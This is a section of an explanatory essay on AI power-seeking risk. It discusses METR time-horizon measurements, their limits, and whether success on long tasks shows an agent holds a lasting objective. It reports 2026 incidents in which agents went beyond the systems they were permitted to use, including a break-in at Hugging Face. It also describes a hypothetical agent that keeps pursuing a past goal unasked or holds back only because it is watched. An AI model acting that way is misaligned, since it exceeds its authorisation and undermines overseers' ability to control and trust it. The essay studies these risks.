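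Even a few people who want power can cause serious harm. Suppose one person in a hundred would take control of a group given the chance. A random group of 100 people then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such person, and a group of 500 has a 99% chance. People who want powerful positions are also more likely to compete for them, so they may be more common among leaders than in the population. Unlike a thousand people chosen at random, a thousand copies of one AI model may all have the same tendencies, so a company could find that almost none of them seek power or that almost all of them do.

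### Training on longer tasks

Developers train AI models to complete long tasks. An agent that tries another method when the first fails earns more reward on such tasks than one that gives up, so this training could favour the flexibility that habits lack.

One way to track progress is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR finds out how long skilled professionals take to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can work alone.

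Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, with a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR has few very long tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

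In January METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about 500 days. It would take about 650 days from the low end of the confidence interval and about 175 from the high end. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

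Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software. In November, METR's researchers published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

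Real projects appear to be harder than METR's self-contained tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. That would put the 50% horizon for this work below about four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues from similar data that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. METR's tasks and real projects aren't exactly comparable, because professionals on real projects know things that METR's participants and agents have to work out. Still, the success rate on OpenAI's shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

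### Long tasks and lasting objectives

Completing a long task is some evidence of goal-directedness, since the agent usually has to deal with setbacks. It is weaker evidence that the agent has one lasting objective, because horizons can also grow for other reasons. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. A 12-hour horizon then corresponds to a 5.6% chance per hour. If better training halves that to 2.8%, the horizon doubles to about 24 hours, even if what the agent is trying to do hasn't changed.

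Skill at particular kinds of work matters too. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Differences in the agent's skills explain this pattern better than differences in how firmly it holds a goal.

An agent's objective may also come entirely from its instructions. It might spend a day making a program faster for one user, then make it slower for another who wants to save electricity. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* contrasts a rat that works towards food throughout an experiment with an infected ant whose behaviour sometimes helps it survive and sometimes harms it. Assuming a single aim helps us predict the rat's behaviour during the experiment, but it would mislead us about the ant's behaviour over a day. Similarly, assuming a single aim could help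 us predict an AI agent's behaviour during each task but mislead us about its behaviour over a week.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents pursued a test's objective by going outside the systems they had permission to use. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents are evidence that an agent can find unauthorised means to an objective during a task. To learn whether the objective lasts, we would have to see what the agent does after the task ends.

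Suppose an agent spends Monday cutting a company's server costs, and on Tuesday someone asks it to write a user manual while it still has access to the servers. If it keeps cutting costs unasked, and looks for another way when someone blocks the first, it has kept Monday's objective after the task ended. If it just writes the manual, it may have no objective beyond its instructions, or it may have one and be holding back because it knows someone is watching. Repeating the test with different second tasks, and with chances to cut costs that the agent has no reason to think anyone is monitoring, would help to distinguish these two explanations.
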